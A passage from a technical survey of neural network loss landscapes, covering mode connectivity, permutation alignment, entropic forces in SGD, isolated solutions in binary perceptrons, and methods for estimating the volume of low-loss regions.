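with t going from 0 to 1. The output stays correct throughout, because (1 − t) + t = 1. The first neuron's weights are then zero, and it can take the work back with negative signs, ending at (−1, −1, 0, 0). Spare neurons do the same in slightly larger networks. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, cite earlier work in which high barriers between solutions appeared with three hidden neurons and vanished with more.

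Early evidence suggested that good solutions in large networks were isolated. Im and colleagues plotted the loss on flat two-dimensional slices through the starting point and the final weights of two optimizers, and a region of high loss always separated the final points. Even switching optimizers after the training accuracy had nearly levelled off led to a different final point. But a slice covers only a tiny part of weight space, and a low-loss path between the final points may curve out of it.

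Two groups independently found such paths in 2018. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues joined two trained networks by two straight segments that meet at a bend. They kept the endpoints fixed and trained the bend by repeatedly picking a random point on the path, computing the loss there and moving the bend to lower it. In the two-weight network, a bend at (1, 1) keeps the loss on the path between (2, ½) and (½, 2) below 0.008, compared with a peak of 0.158 on the straight line.

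On CIFAR-10, the test error in the middle of a straight line between two networks rose to 90% for VGG-16, no better than guessing among ten classes, and to 66% for a wide ResNet. Along a path with one trained bend, the training loss and test error stayed nearly constant. These paths were not unique, since two runs for the same pair of VGG-16 networks produced bends that were 29.6 units apart, when the endpoints were 50 units apart.

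Garipov and colleagues also tested whether the paths merely follow symmetries. They averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of a second network farther along the path. Averaging the predictions of two networks that compute the same function cannot reduce the error, but the error began to fall when the second network was about a tenth of the way along. At 40%, the pair was as accurate as the two endpoints averaged together. The function therefore changes along the path while its accuracy stays about the same.

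Draxler and colleagues borrowed the nudged elastic band from chemistry, where researchers use it to find the easiest route for a reaction. They place a chain of networks, called pivots, on the straight line between two solutions. At each pivot they compute the loss gradient, drop its component along the chain, and step downhill with what remains. If they kept that component, the pivots would slide off the highest stretch towards the ends, and the method would miss the barrier it is meant to measure. After each round they space the pivots out again, and occasionally they add new ones where the loss between neighbours is too high.

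Draxler and colleagues looked for low-loss paths between ten trained networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For ResNets and DenseNets, the training loss along the paths stayed essentially the same as at the ends, while the test error rose slightly. Joining a path from A to B with one from B to C gives a path from A to C whose highest loss is the higher of the two peaks, so linking every network to a single one gives an upper bound for all pairs. From these results, they conjecture that the weight settings below a low loss threshold form one connected region. Their evidence covers only solutions that SGD finds, so it does not show whether other low-loss settings belong to the same region.

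Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, extended the paths to higher dimensions. They found triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional counterparts that have low loss throughout and join together to connect many independently trained networks.

### When a straight line is enough

Some pairs of networks need no bend. The usual measure is the loss barrier, the largest excess of the loss on the straight line over a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

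max over λ of L(λθ_A + (1−λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1−λ)L(θ_B)

where λ runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected. A 2020 study led by Jonathan Frankle trained a network for k epochs, copied it, and continued training each copy with the data in a different order. Once k was large enough, though still small compared with the full length of training, the finished copies were linearly connected. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and also saw the barrier fall quickly as k increased.

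Networks trained from different starting points usually have a high barrier between them, partly because their neurons are in different orders. In the network with two hidden neurons, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) compute the same function, but their average (½, ½, ½, ½) gives an output of ½ and has a loss of 0.125. Swapping the two neurons in the second network makes it identical to the first. In 2022 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that for wide enough networks, some reordering nearly always removes the barrier.

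*Git Re-Basin*, by Ainsworth and colleagues (2023), gave practical methods for finding the reordering. One, weight matching, searches for the permutations that bring the two weight vectors as close together as possible. It worked only on wide networks. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 had to be 32 times its normal width and VGG-16 four times.

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) showed that width alone can be enough to make independently trained networks average well, without permuting their neurons. Most researchers had assumed that width helped by offering more permutations to choose from. At 32 times normal width, averaging two ResNet-20s directly lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 5.1 points when one was first permuted by weight matching.

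They explain this by the way the two networks combine. In very wide networks, each network's weights barely respond to the other's internal signals, so the averaged network runs both computations side by side. Each layer halves the signals, so after ℓ layers the output is (½)^ℓ times the sum of the two original outputs. In a small example, the average (½, ½, ½, ½), the two layers give ¼ × (1 + 1) = ½, and doubling the output corrects it.

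Shrinking all of a classifier's outputs by the same factor leaves its labels unchanged but makes its predictions underconfident, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues therefore rescaled the outputs at each point on the line before measuring the loss, and the barrier in ResNet-20 was then 0.087. The straight line itself still leaves the acceptable region, but scaling the last layer's weights has the same effect as rescaling the outputs and turns the line into a curved path that stays inside the region or close to it.

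A follow-up by Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, returns to permutations but searches for ones that minimize interference between two networks, rather than ones that make them similar. These permutations reduce the width needed. With rescaled outputs, the loss stayed low across the whole triangle whose corners are the two networks and their sum. The method can also combine a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing.

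In transformers, reordering neurons is not enough. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also rotate the residual stream, the set of signals that every layer reads and adds to. They tune the alignment by gradient descent on the loss near the midpoint of the line, while the function at each end stays exactly the same. The loss barriers for small vision transformers and a six-layer version of GPT-2 were:

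| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The remaining barrier of 0.41 in the language model is not negligible. At the worst point, the typical probability given to the correct next token is about a third lower than expected from the endpoints.

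Linear connections have been harder to find on larger data sets. Tran and colleagues reinitialized parts of a transformer, retrained those parts from different seeds and aligned the results. When they replaced only the first attention layer, they reliably found linear connections. When they replaced the whole model, they found them on small data sets but not on ImageNet, WikiText-103, Enwik8 or the One Billion Word benchmark, even after trying many orders of the heads. They caution that no one can confirm that an alignment is the best possible, so a failed search does not prove that no linear connection exists. Their alignment also leaves out the rotations of the residual stream that allowed Theus and colleagues to find linear connections.

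After alignment, a straight path connects network A to a relabelled copy of network B, which computes the same function as B but is at a different point in weight space. The curved paths found in 2018 connect the original trained networks, so they are more direct evidence that the region is connected.

### Why training may stay near one end of a path

Points on a low-loss path can differ greatly in how much disturbance they tolerate. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, trained ResNet-20s that learn a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. At 32 times normal width, averaging the means of two networks preserved much of their accuracy. But adding random noise of the learned size to the weights removed most of the averaged network's accuracy, while hardly affecting the original networks. This happens because signals are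 weaker in the averaged network, so the same noise is about twice as large relative to each layer's output. Halving the noise largely closed the gap.

SGD adds noise of its own at every step, so differences in tolerance may affect where training goes. Di Carlo and colleagues illustrate this with a valley whose floor is perfectly level:

V(x, y) = ½g(y)x²

Here y runs along the valley and x across it. The loss is zero wherever x = 0, and g(y) > 0 is the steepness of the walls at position y. Suppose the weights roll downhill while white noise of temperature T shakes them. If x moves much faster than y, it settles into fluctuations with variance T/g(y) before y has changed much. The slope of V pushes y with a force of −½g′(y)x², and averaging over x gives

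−½g′(y) · T/g(y) = −(T/2) · d ln g(y)/dy

So y moves as if it were in a potential of (T/2) ln g(y), which is lowest where the walls are least steep. Di Carlo and colleagues give T ln g(y) instead, because their force equation omits the factor ½ in V. Integrating the stationary distribution exp(−V/T) over x confirms the (T/2) ln g(y) form, since it gives a probability for y proportional to 1/√g(y). With m steep directions of curvature g(y), the potential is (m/2)T ln g(y), so T ln g(y) is correct when there are two.

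Curvature has a much larger effect when there are many steep directions. If the curvature is ten times higher in the middle of the valley than at the ends, the middle is only about three times less likely with one steep direction, but ten billion times less likely with twenty.

Physicists call such a force entropic. It arises because there are more low-loss settings where the valley is wide, not because the loss differs along its floor, and it disappears when T is zero. Oscillation and label noise push weights towards flatter places in the same way. The logarithm depends on the noise being white. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, x has the same spread everywhere and the potential is proportional to g(y) itself, which also favours flat places.

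To look for this force in real networks, Di Carlo and colleagues trained several wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and used the nudged elastic band method to find paths between them. The loss along the paths was often slightly lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends, both in the steepest direction and in total. Along one path, the estimated leading curvatures all rose together, and in that case the force adds up over many directions.

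Di Carlo and colleagues argue against the drop in loss as the cause of the rise in curvature, although lower loss and higher curvature often go together. They point out that the loss fell only between the first two pivots and then stayed level, while the curvature kept climbing. A smaller learning rate is not an obvious explanation either, because the lowest rate used for the paths was 0.001, which is higher than the 0.00016 at which training of the endpoints finished.

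They then placed networks at points inside a path and trained them further. Ordinary SGD moved the weights off the path, so they used a modified version that takes 15 normal steps and then moves the weights to the nearest point on the path. Returning to the path after every step would have removed the sideways fluctuations that create the force.

The networks moved back towards the nearest end, and those that started deeper inside took longer. Their loss rose on the last stretch, since it was higher at the end than at the next pivot. This fits Sadrtdinov and colleagues' free-energy view of SGD, in which a system settles at a somewhat higher loss when that gives it more room to fluctuate.

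In the toy model, the temperature is roughly proportional to η/B, where B is the batch size. The return was indeed faster with smaller batches, but the time it took grew about exponentially with batch size, more steeply than the proportionality would suggest. Higher learning rates also made the return faster, even when Di Carlo and colleagues measured time as the number of updates multiplied by η to account for the longer steps. Adam and SGD with momentum returned faster than plain SGD.

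In the experiment with copies separated at epoch k, the curvature again had a bump in the middle of the straight lines between the finished copies. In relative terms, the loss varied more than the curvature along these lines for small k, and the curvature varied more for larger k. The bump in curvature therefore persisted to larger k than the barrier in loss did. The same pattern appeared with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. Di Carlo and colleagues infer that differences in loss determine the broad region early in training, and that entropic forces matter more for the final position within it.

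The evidence has two main gaps. The nudged elastic band lowers the loss along a path but does not minimize curvature, so flatter routes between the same networks may exist. Free SGD also left the path, so the experiment measured a force along one chosen line and did not show that unrestricted training returns to the same endpoint. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge the bias in their choice of paths, but note that the elastic band and straight lines gave similar curvature profiles.

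They also describe the barriers as statistical, meaning that noisy training can cross them but is very unlikely to. Two networks can therefore belong to the same connected region of low loss even if training that starts at one would almost never reach the other.

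## Models in which most solutions are isolated points

In a perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1, almost every solution is an isolated point, with no other solution nearby. Physicists began to predict this in 1989, and mathematicians completed the proof in 2026. The good solutions of large networks, by contrast, seem to form connected regions.

A perceptron is a network with a single output neuron. It multiplies each of N inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the sum. Suppose it has to learn αN examples, each with N random inputs of +1 or −1 and a random label y of +1 or −1. It classifies an example correctly if

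y(w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N) > 0

The left-hand side is the example's margin. A solution is a weight setting with a positive margin on every example, so the set of solutions is the acceptable region when the loss counts errors and the threshold is zero.

### Gardner's volume

When the weights are continuous, multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no label, so only their direction matters, and each direction is a point on a sphere. Each example rules out half of the sphere. In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated what fraction of the sphere is typically left after αN examples, now called the Gardner volume. *The space of interactions in neural networks* (Mézard, 1989) rederives the result by adding one example or one weight at a time.

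With two weights, the sphere is a circle. If the inputs can be any real numbers, four examples generally cut it into eight arcs, one for each labelling of the examples that the perceptron can learn. The other eight of the 16 possible labellings have no solution. Averaged over all 16 labellings, the fraction of the circle that remains is 1/16, as if each example had halved it.

In general the average volume is 2^(−αN). For large N the typical volume falls faster than the average and vanishes at α = 2. A perceptron with continuous weights can therefore learn about two random examples per weight. Thomas Cover had already shown this in 1965 by counting regions. Below this capacity the solutions form a single convex region, so every point on the straight line between two solutions is also a solution.

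If each of the N weights must be ±1, there are only 2^N possible settings, the corners of a hypercube. Each example rules out about half of them, so the expected number of solutions is about 2^((1−α)N), and above α = 1 there are almost certainly none. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered materials, to predict a lower capacity of about 0.83. They also gave a simpler estimate of α ≈ 0.85, the point where the Gardner volume has shrunk to 1/2^N of the sphere and so should contain only about one corner. They attributed the small difference to the shape of the remaining region, which is not completely random.

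The proof took more than three decades. *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (Ding and Sun, 2018) showed that solutions exist below the predicted value, and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) showed that none exist above it. Each result depended on an unproved numerical condition. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) verified both conditions by computer, establishing the capacity as 0.8330786.

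### Why typical solutions are frozen

Flipping one ±1 weight raises or lowers every example's margin by 2. In a solution with N = 10,001 weights and 5,000 examples, if the margins are spread like the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, about 80 examples have the smallest possible margin, which is 1. A flip makes each of these margins negative with probability ½, so they all stay positive with a probability of about 10⁻²⁴. Even with 10,001 weights to flip, there is almost certainly no other solution one flip away.

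As k grows, there are more ways to choose which k of the N weights to flip, about e^(k(1 + ln(N/k))), but flipping them also breaks more examples. The chance that a given combination breaks none is about e^(−c√(kN)) for some constant c. If k is a small enough fraction of N, c√(kN) is larger than k(1 + ln(N/k)), so there are no solutions at that distance. At larger distances k(1 + ln(N/k)) is larger, and solutions exist. The nearest other solution therefore differs in a fixed fraction of the N weights.

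Statistical physicists call an isolated solution frozen, meaning that no small change to the weights leads to another solution. The term describes the set of solutions, so it applies whether or not training has stopped.

Huang and Kabashima (2014), in *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses*, derived this picture of isolated solutions with the replica method. They calculated how many solutions lie at each distance from a randomly chosen one. For every α above zero, they found no other solutions closer than a minimum distance, which was proportional to N and grew with α.

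The first proofs were for the symmetric perceptron, which requires the weighted sum for each example to lie between −κ√N and κ√N for some fixed κ. If w is a solution, so is −w, which makes the number of solutions easier to control. The proofs use a "planted" version of the model, which picks a solution first and then draws examples that it satisfies. The counting argument above shows that this solution is isolated. The hard part is extending this result to ordinary random examples, which requires showing that the number of solutions stays close to its average.

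*Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron* (Perkins and Xu, 2021) proved that most solutions of this model are isolated, under an assumption about one explicit function. *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron* (Abbe, Li and Sly, 2021), from the same month, gave a proof without the assumption. By Perkins and Xu's formula, for κ = 1 and one example per weight, any other solution differs from a typical one in more than about 1.1% of the weights. Two settings of the weights chosen at random differ in about half of them.

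In the ordinary perceptron, the typical number of solutions is exponentially smaller than the average, so the transfer from the planted version fails. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) avoids the transfer by letting the number of examples vary at random, following a Poisson distribution. If the examples are grouped by which weight settings they rule out, the number in each group is then independent of the others. Gong and Li use this independence, and the fact that an extra example can only remove solutions, to bound the share of solutions with close neighbours without knowing how many solutions there are. For every α above zero, with high probability all but a fraction e^(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN flips, where c and δ are positive constants that depend on α.

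### The solutions that algorithms find

If almost every solution is isolated, an algorithm that changes a few weights at a time should have great difficulty finding one. Huang and Kabashima gave this as the reason local search slows down as networks grow. Yet *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) lists four simple algorithms that find solutions up to values of α between about 0.69 and 0.75, in time that grows almost linearly with N.

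Baldassi and colleagues took solutions found by such algorithms and walked at random from each one to neighbouring solutions. The walks reached distances proportional to N, so these solutions were not isolated. To find out how such solutions can exist, they changed the way of counting. Let 𝒩(w, d) be the number of solutions that differ from the solution w in a fraction d of the weights. They gave each solution a weight of 𝒩(w, d)^y, so that a large y favours solutions with many neighbours, and calculated the local entropy

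S(d) = (1/N) ln 𝒩(w, d)

Typical solutions have no positive local entropy near d = 0. The favoured solutions have positive local entropy at every α below capacity, and near d = 0 it is almost as high as if every weight setting were a solution. Rare, dense clusters of solutions therefore exist among the isolated ones. The calculation again relies on the replica method, but the random walks and other numerical estimates agree with it.

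A solution can have so many neighbours when its margins are large. With 10,000 weights and a margin of at least 50 on every example, any 24 flips leave all the examples correct, because each flip lowers a margin by at most 2. A typical solution has dozens of examples that a single flip may make incorrect. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) prove in *Binary perceptron* that almost all solutions with margins somewhat above the required minimum belong to connected clusters whose diameter is proportional to N.

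Abbe and colleagues also prove that, at small α, there is a cluster that spans nearly the whole space, and that an algorithm finds solutions in it in about N² steps. The algorithm sets most of the weights arbitrarily and the rest in blocks. For each block, it takes the examples with the lowest margins so far and gives each weight the sign that raises the margin on most of them. To show that the resulting solutions are connected, they flip one of the arbitrarily set weights, run the algorithm again and construct a chain of solutions between the two results. The proof covers only very small α. In the ordinary perceptron with a required margin of zero, the first block would need more weights than the network has once α exceeds about 0.006.

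The scope of the proofs differs between the two models. Here κ√N is the minimum margin in the ordinary perceptron and Z is a standard normal variable:

| Result | Ordinary ±1 perceptron | Symmetric ±1 perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.833 for κ = 0 | −ln 2 / ln P(\|Z\| ≤ κ) for every κ > 0 |
| Almost all solutions are isolated | Every κ, every α with solutions | Every κ > 0, every α below capacity |
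| One cluster spans nearly the whole space | Small α, diameter at least (1 − ε)N for any chosen ε > 0 | Small α, diameter N |
| Some cluster has a diameter proportional to N | Every α below capacity, if the capacity is sharp and does not jump as κ rises | Every α below capacity |

Large clusters exist, but algorithms might not end up in them. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (Li and Schoenbach, 2026) studies online algorithms, which permanently fix the sign of one weight at a time. When only a few weights remain, any two solutions still available differ in only a few signs, so neither is isolated. To reach an isolated solution, the algorithm must therefore find the only combination of the remaining signs that works. Li and Schoenbach prove that the probability of this goes to zero as N grows, however much computing time the algorithm uses. One online algorithm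 provably finds solutions up to α = 0.327, so those solutions must be among the rare ones with close neighbours.

An algorithm is stable if its output changes little when the examples change slightly. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* that a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.84. According to Gong and Li, this probability goes to zero if the algorithm almost always finds some solution.

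Nobody has proved at what α efficient learning stops. Baldassi and colleagues calculate that the local entropy curves change shape at α ≈ 0.77, a little above the highest value their algorithms reached. They suggest that the densest clusters belong to one huge connected structure below this point, which breaks up above it. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) presents the stronger conjecture that once this structure breaks up, learning becomes hard even for sophisticated algorithms, although exponentially many solutions still exist. Abbe and colleagues leave open whether the spanning cluster disappears at the α where efficient algorithms fail.

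The dense clusters also matter for accuracy on new data. Baldassi and colleagues studied perceptrons that learn from examples labelled by another ±1 perceptron, the "teacher". The solutions that algorithms found classified new examples better than typical solutions did, even though the teacher is itself an isolated solution.

### Continuous weights and deeper networks

*Subdominant Dense Clusters* also reports a test on a multilayer network with about ten million ±1 weights. The network learned the entire MNIST training set of handwritten digits and misclassified 1.25% of new digits. Random walks from the trained network again moved through a large connected cluster of solutions, and the solutions they reached later did worse on new digits than the trained network. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016), by the same group, extends the theory to weights with several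 discrete levels and again finds mostly isolated solutions alongside rare dense regions.

Strict isolation cannot carry over to continuous weights. If every margin is positive, a small enough change to the weights keeps them all positive, so every solution has a ball of other solutions around it. The same holds for any weight setting whose loss is strictly below the threshold c of an acceptable region, if the loss is continuous. A contrast between many narrow solutions and a few wide ones can still carry over. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes an analysis of networks with one or two layers of continuous weights, in which rare, very wide minima exist among far more numerous narrow ones.

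The argument is more tentative for deep networks. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) suggests that SGD drifts towards regions of high local entropy because its noise is stronger in steep directions, which pushes the weights out of sharp minima more easily.

Narrow minima may outnumber wide ones without taking up most of the acceptable region, because a region that is 10% wider in each of 1,000 directions has about 10⁴¹ times the volume. In the ±1 perceptron, one can determine which kind of solution is typical by counting solutions, but with continuous weights one has to measure volumes.

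Low-loss paths connect the solutions that SGD finds in deep networks, but this doesn't rule out that most solutions are isolated. In the ±1 perceptron at small α, the solutions that the majority-vote algorithm finds are also connected to one another, even though almost all other solutions are isolated.

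## Measuring the size of the acceptable region

The usual way to estimate the volume of an acceptable region is to start from one trained network and measure how far its weights can move in random directions before the network fails.

### The random-direction estimator

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, used the method with a loss threshold of 0.1. They drew a random direction u in weight space, moved the weights along it, and found the distance r(u) at which the loss crossed the threshold. After repeating this for k directions, one estimates the volume as

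V ≈ ωₙ · (1/k) Σ r(uᵢ)ⁿ

where n is the number of weights and ωₙ the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. With two weights, ωₙ is π, and the formula averages the area πr² over the directions.

The result is a local volume, because it covers only the points that a straight line from the trained network can reach without leaving the region. In the two-weight example with c = 0.005, a line from (1, 1) stays inside the acceptable band for 0.07 to 1.18 units, depending on its direction, although the band is infinitely long.

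The average of rⁿ is easy to estimate in two dimensions but hard in many. Suppose n is 1,000 and r is 1.1 in one direction in a million and 1 in all the others. Since 1.1 to the power 1,000 is about 2.5 × 10⁴¹, the true average is about 2.5 × 10³⁵, and almost all of it comes from the rare long directions. A sample of 3,000 directions, the number Huang and colleagues used, has a 99.7% chance of missing all of these, in which case it gives an average of 1.

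Long directions are rare because a random direction in a high-dimensional space has a small component along almost every axis. For an ellipsoid with radii R₁ to Rₙ,

1/r² = Σ uᵢ²/Rᵢ²

and each uᵢ² is about 1/n, so 1/r² is close to the average of 1/Rᵢ². The short axes dominate that average. If half of 1,000 axes have radius 1 and the other half radius 10, r is usually about 1.41 and rⁿ about 10¹⁴⁸. The true value is the product of the radii, 10⁵⁰⁰, so a typical sample is too small by about 350 orders of magnitude.

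### Sampling the long directions

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, reduce this error by sampling long directions more often and correcting for it. They multiply each random direction u by a preconditioner, a matrix P with determinant 1 that stretches u where the region is likely to be long. They then measure r along v = Pu and average rⁿ/|v|ⁿ. In the ellipsoid above, the ideal P multiplies u's components along the short axes by 1/√10 and those along the long axes by √10, so every sample gives exactly 10⁵⁰⁰.

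For a quadratic loss, the ideal P is proportional to H^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian, but this matrix is too big to compute for a large network. Scherlis and Belrose therefore use the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps for each weight as a rough guide to the curvature. On a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, using these averages raised the estimate about as much as using the exact diagonal of the Hessian. Surprisingly, using the full Hessian hardly raised it.

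A higher estimate of the volume is almost certainly a better one. The average of rⁿ/|v|ⁿ has the right expected value, so the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻ᵐ. The average is usually too low. Scherlis and Belrose say they do not know how close even their improved estimates are to the true volume.

### Loss or behaviour, and infinite volumes

Scherlis and Belrose mostly set the threshold on the change in behaviour rather than on the loss. They measure this change by the KL divergence from the trained network's predictions to those of the displaced network, averaged over a set of inputs. The KL divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise, so the trained network is always at its minimum, even if training stopped on a slope of the loss. It can also be computed without correct answers. A loss threshold is more directly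 connected to training, but it also admits networks that make different predictions.

Under either threshold, the ordinary volume can be infinite. For example, if a pixel is black in every image, its weights can take any value without changing the outputs on those images. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight each point by the Gaussian distribution from which the weights were drawn before training. The local volume is then the probability that a random initialization lands in the region. A weight with an initial standard deviation of 1 contributes a factor of 1 if it does not affect the outputs, and about 0.008 if it has to stay within 0.01 of zero.

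For Pythia-31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate this probability at one in 10 to the power 3.6 × 10⁸. The threshold was a KL divergence of 0.01 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), measured on 20 passages of text. That is nearly 12 decimal digits, or 39 bits, per weight, which is suspiciously high because language models usually work well with 16 bits per weight. One likely reason is that they underestimate the volume. Another is that the Gaussian gives very little probability to weights that have grown far beyond their initial scale.

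The comparisons between networks are more useful than the absolute numbers. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, and also trained one of them to misclassify a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network performed as well as the other on the ordinary training images but badly on new ones. Its local volume was smaller, even when they measured behaviour only on the ordinary training images.

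Local volume also tended to shrink during training. In Pythia-31M it dropped quickly at first and then declined smoothly. The poisoned classifier had the larger volume for much of training, and its volume fell below the other classifier's only at around step 30,000, when its error on new images began to diverge. This fits an information-theory interpretation in which the negative logarithm of the probability is the number of bits needed to specify the network's behaviour, and a network that has learned more takes more bits to specify.

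### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, characterize a solution by how fast its volume shrinks as the threshold tightens. Let V(c) be the volume of the weight settings near a minimum whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most c. As c approaches zero,

V(c) ~ c^λ

up to a constant and sometimes a power of log(1/c). The exponent λ, which no longer stands for weight decay here, is the local learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

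At an ordinary minimum, where the loss curves upwards in all n directions, the region is an ellipsoid. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) gives its volume as

V(c) = ωₙ (2c)^(n/2) / √(det H)

so λ is n/2, whatever the curvatures are. An ordinary minimum with two weights has λ = 1. In the two-weight network, the loss is at most c where ab lies within √(2c) of 1. The width of this band is proportional to √c, and its length within a fixed neighbourhood hardly depends on c, so λ is only ½.

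An ordinary curved direction thus contributes ½ to the exponent, and a flat one contributes 0. A direction in which the loss rises as x⁴ contributes ¼, because x can reach c^(1/4). If the target in the two-weight network is 0 instead of 1, the solutions are two crossing lines, and the area of the acceptable region near the crossing is proportional to √c · log(1/c). The exponent is still ½, but the logarithm makes the region larger.

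Unlike a volume, λ indicates how many directions the data constrain. When c is small, that number affects the volume more than the curvatures do. For example, if c = 10⁻⁶ and a direction has curvature 1 within a neighbourhood of radius 1, halving the curvature raises the volume by 41%, while making the direction flat raises it about 700-fold. But λ is the same for a bowl of curvature 1 and one of curvature 100, and it describes the limit as c goes to zero, which no real threshold reaches.

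For a large network, researchers estimate λ by sampling. They draw weights with probability proportional to exp(−τL), where τ is large, and add a pull towards the trained weights to keep the samples nearby. Each ordinary curved direction then adds 1/(2τ) to the average loss, so multiplying the average increase in loss by τ gives an estimate of λ. *From Global to Local* (2025) uses λ as a benchmark for such samplers, and *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses it to follow small transformers as they learn to sort.

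Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated λ for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and measured how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher estimated λ were less compressible. When the models were compressed by storing the weights with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. These results are an independent check on the estimates, which can't be compared with the true λ because nobody knows it for a large transformer.

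Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, questioned how local such estimates are. In Pythia-1B, the usual sampling settings moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions. A pull towards the original weights strong enough to prevent this determined the estimate by itself. They instead confined the samples to a region where the predictions stay the same, and examined 144 components of the model at 154 checkpoints on a bracket-matching task. When a component's total curvature changed between checkpoints, the effect of removing it tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model.

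Scherlis and Belrose's estimates for Pythia-31M grew roughly as c^(n/2), the rate for an ordinary minimum, so raising the threshold c tenfold made the region about 15 million orders of magnitude larger. They suggest that the exponent is higher than in studies of λ because they used KL divergence or Gaussian weighting. But sampling along random lines would tend to give this exponent even if most directions were flat. A random line almost always has a component in some curved direction, so r grows like √c and rⁿ like c^(n/2).

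### The rescaling objection

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat solutions generalize better, meaning that they work better on new data. In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected that rescaling the weights can make a solution arbitrarily sharp without changing the function the network computes, as it does along the curve ab = 1. Sharpness alone therefore cannot determine how well a network generalizes.

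One reply is to measure displacements relative to the size of the weights. Huang and colleagues scale each random direction to match the norms of the network's filters (groups of weights that act together). In the two-weight network, changing each weight by a given percentage changes ab by the same amount at every solution, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equally sharp by this measure.

Volume is also less sensitive to rescaling than sharpness is. Multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 stretches the plane in one direction and squeezes it equally in the other. This preserves areas and straight lines and maps the acceptable band onto itself, so both solutions have the same local area. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) give a similar example in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. In larger networks, rescaling can still change the volume. If a neuron has 500 incoming weights and 10 outgoing ones, doubling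 the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones multiplies the volume by 2⁴⁹⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷.

The Gaussian weighting does not remove the problem either, since it favours solutions with small weights. The density of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 is about e⁴⁹ times lower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). The local learning coefficient is the same at both points. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that Lau and colleagues proved that the coefficient is unchanged by any smooth, reversible change of coordinates.

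### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is that training tends to find solutions that occupy more of weight space. This explains why networks generalize only if these solutions also work better on new data. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) supports both claims with experiments in which networks trained without gradients generalized similarly to networks trained with SGD.

The strongest form of the hypothesis treats training as Bayesian sampling, so among solutions with equal loss, a region's probability is proportional to its volume under the initial distribution. *Patterning* (2026) explains that such sampling favours solutions with a lower λ. Scherlis and Belrose think the strong form is probably false for real networks, partly because gradient noise is stronger in steep directions. They find it more plausible that volume determines which of several separate regions training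 ends up in.

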